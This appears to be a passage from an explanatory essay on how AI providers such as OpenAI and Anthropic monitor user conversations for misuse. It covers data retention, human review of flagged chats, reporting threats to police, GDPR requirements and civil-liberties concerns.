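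The provider also learns less. In the espionage case, Anthropic's staff could study the attackers' methods and improve the classifiers afterwards. Under the new system, conversations aren't used to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec, so a new method of attack may remain known only to the customer that discovered it. An attacker who uses stolen keys from five companies might cause a minor alert at each. Nobody will see the whole operation unless the automated system compares customers or the companies share what they find.

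OpenAI lets customers share content voluntarily to appeal a decision or help an investigation. A contract could require customers to report confirmed attempts at catastrophic misuse. This would keep routine alerts private and cover the few cases where not reporting is most dangerous. However, a customer who was the attacker would break the contract.

### What happens to ordinary users' conversations

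None of this applies to users of the companies' consumer products. Anthropic was already keeping conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, so its June rule didn't affect those plans. OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that the company may monitor any user-submitted content to prevent illegal activity and misuse. OpenAI generally keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It also deletes temporary chats within 30 days. It can keep material longer for legal, security or safety reasons. For example, if it has banned an account or some of its content for breaking the rules, it may keep the data to guard against further abuse, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how long.

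Consumers therefore have less privacy from the provider than a bank does, even though their conversations may be more personal. One explanation is that few people have their own cloud storage and security team. Another is that large banks have more bargaining power because they can refuse to buy a product. Anthropic redesigned its system after enough of them objected.

Most flags are false alarms, so human reviewers will mainly read innocent people's conversations. If a user has 1,000 harmless conversations a year, and the monitor flags each with an independent probability of 0.05%, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39%. If a second automated check clears 99% of these flags before a person looks, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of the user's conversations falls to about 0.5%. With 10 million such users, reviewers would still read conversations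 from about 50,000 people a year.

These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic's policy doesn't state how many conversations its reviewers open. Publishing a yearly count, with the share that turned out to be harmless, would help outsiders judge whether the intrusion is proportionate. It would reveal nothing about any individual and very little that an attacker could use.

OpenAI warns that the administrators of a business account may be able to read its users' content. When a company reviews its own alerts, its staff gain privacy from the AI provider but not from their employer, which can discipline or dismiss them.

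### Telling the authorities

Even zero retention has an exception for child sexual abuse material. US law requires providers to report apparent cases. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, regardless of the customer's retention terms. Reviewers will presumably see some innocent images, such as a doctor's photograph of a patient.

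For weapons and violence, companies rely mainly on their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows it to share personal data with government authorities, other companies in the industry or other third parties, in compliance with the law, to protect the public's safety. It can also share data if it determines in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting anyone, and users can't tell from it what would lead the company to call the police.

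In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who would carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company considered alerting the Canadian police when it banned the account, but decided against it because it judged that the activity didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. When this became known after the attack, Canadian politicians asked why the company hadn't shared the information and whether a company should make such decisions at all.

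With hindsight the threshold looks too high, but a lower one also has drawbacks. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one of the owners would go on to attack someone. If the provider reported all of them to the police, it would be reporting 999 people who would never attack anyone, including novelists and angry teenagers. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next, because a quiet check of existing records harms an innocent person much less than an armed visit.

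A ban alone is a poor response to a person who seems dangerous. They lose the model's help but can go elsewhere, where the provider can't see whether their plans become more definite. Greenblatt's plan for preventing bioterrorism would refer anyone caught to the FBI. It avoids this problem because it applies to a narrow service whose customers know the terms and have proved who they are.

Private monitoring systems make it harder to report threats to the police. If OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity, it can tell the police which customer the alert came from, but it can't show them the conversation or judge how credible the threat is. The police would have to get the records from the customer, and the system may delete them after 30 days.

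### What EU data-protection law requires

Under the GDPR, a company may monitor for misuse only if it has a legal basis for processing the personal data involved. It will often rely on "legitimate interests". Article 6 then requires that the processing be necessary for the interest in question and that the rights of the people affected not outweigh that interest. Preventing mass casualties is a legitimate interest, but whether it justifies reading a particular conversation depends on how likely the monitoring is to help and whether a less intrusive method would work as well.

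Article 5 also requires a company to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, keep it no longer than necessary, and not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. The choice of 30 days is therefore a legal question as well as a technical one. Cases in which users worked on a project for weeks support a period of roughly that length, but a company should be able to show what it would miss with a shorter one.

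Sensitive data are harder to process lawfully. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing information about matters such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. People discuss all these things with chatbots, and a monitor looking for biological weapons misuse will inevitably process many conversations about illness. The provider therefore also needs one of the exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

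Under Article 21 of the GDPR, users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. It could probably show such grounds for catastrophic misuse, since attackers could otherwise avoid monitoring by objecting. The argument is weaker for minor breaches of the company's rules.

Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Blocking one answer probably doesn't qualify, but permanently closing an account that someone depends on for their work might. Such decisions are lawful only in certain circumstances, and in most of those the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision. That is hard to do if the system prevents the provider's staff from reading anything. If OpenAI suspended a self-employed programmer because of an alert's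 category and severity, the programmer would have to share the conversation to get a proper appeal.

The law also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. When an AI provider serves a business customer, the provider is usually the processor. If it monitors traffic for its own safety purposes, it may become a controller for that monitoring and take on all of a controller's duties. The provider's role is easier to defend if the customer holds the data and reviews the alerts, but automated scanning still counts as processing, and personal data still count as personal data when encrypted.

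The Next Web describes storage by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR, which is more accurate than calling it illegal. Apeksha Kaushik, a Gartner analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says designs like OpenAI's may fit the GDPR and US health privacy rules, depending on the details and on guidance from regulators. Article 35 of the GDPR also requires companies that process data at this scale and risk to assess the effects on people's privacy before they start.

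### Objections on grounds of civil liberties

Even lawful monitoring can be objectionable on privacy grounds. Altman, who heads a company that does such monitoring, raises this concern in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). He writes that people tell AI systems increasingly personal things, and compares these conversations to those people have with a doctor or a lawyer. He considers it extremely important to society to protect the right to privacy in using AI.

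Even doctors and lawyers may sometimes break a confidence to prevent serious harm, so they are a useful comparison for AI providers. But they learn of the danger while helping one person, whereas an AI provider searches everyone's conversations for it, including those of people it has no reason to suspect. Some users who know this may stop asking about an embarrassing illness or a frightening thought, and those who most need advice could be the first to stop.

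Monitoring can also be used for other purposes. Once a provider can search all its traffic for weapons projects, it can use the same equipment with different instructions to look for fraud, political activity or criticism of a government. Anthropic already uses self-assessment to find scams and child abuse. Few people would object to looking for either, but the company chose those targets itself, and a future owner or government could choose others.

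Technical protections help less against political surveillance than against a prying employee. A sealed system that outputs only a category and a severity would keep the text of a dissident's conversation private, but it would still identify the dissident if "dissent" became one of the categories. An effective safeguard would also have to cover the list of categories, for instance by publishing it and requiring independent approval for any addition.
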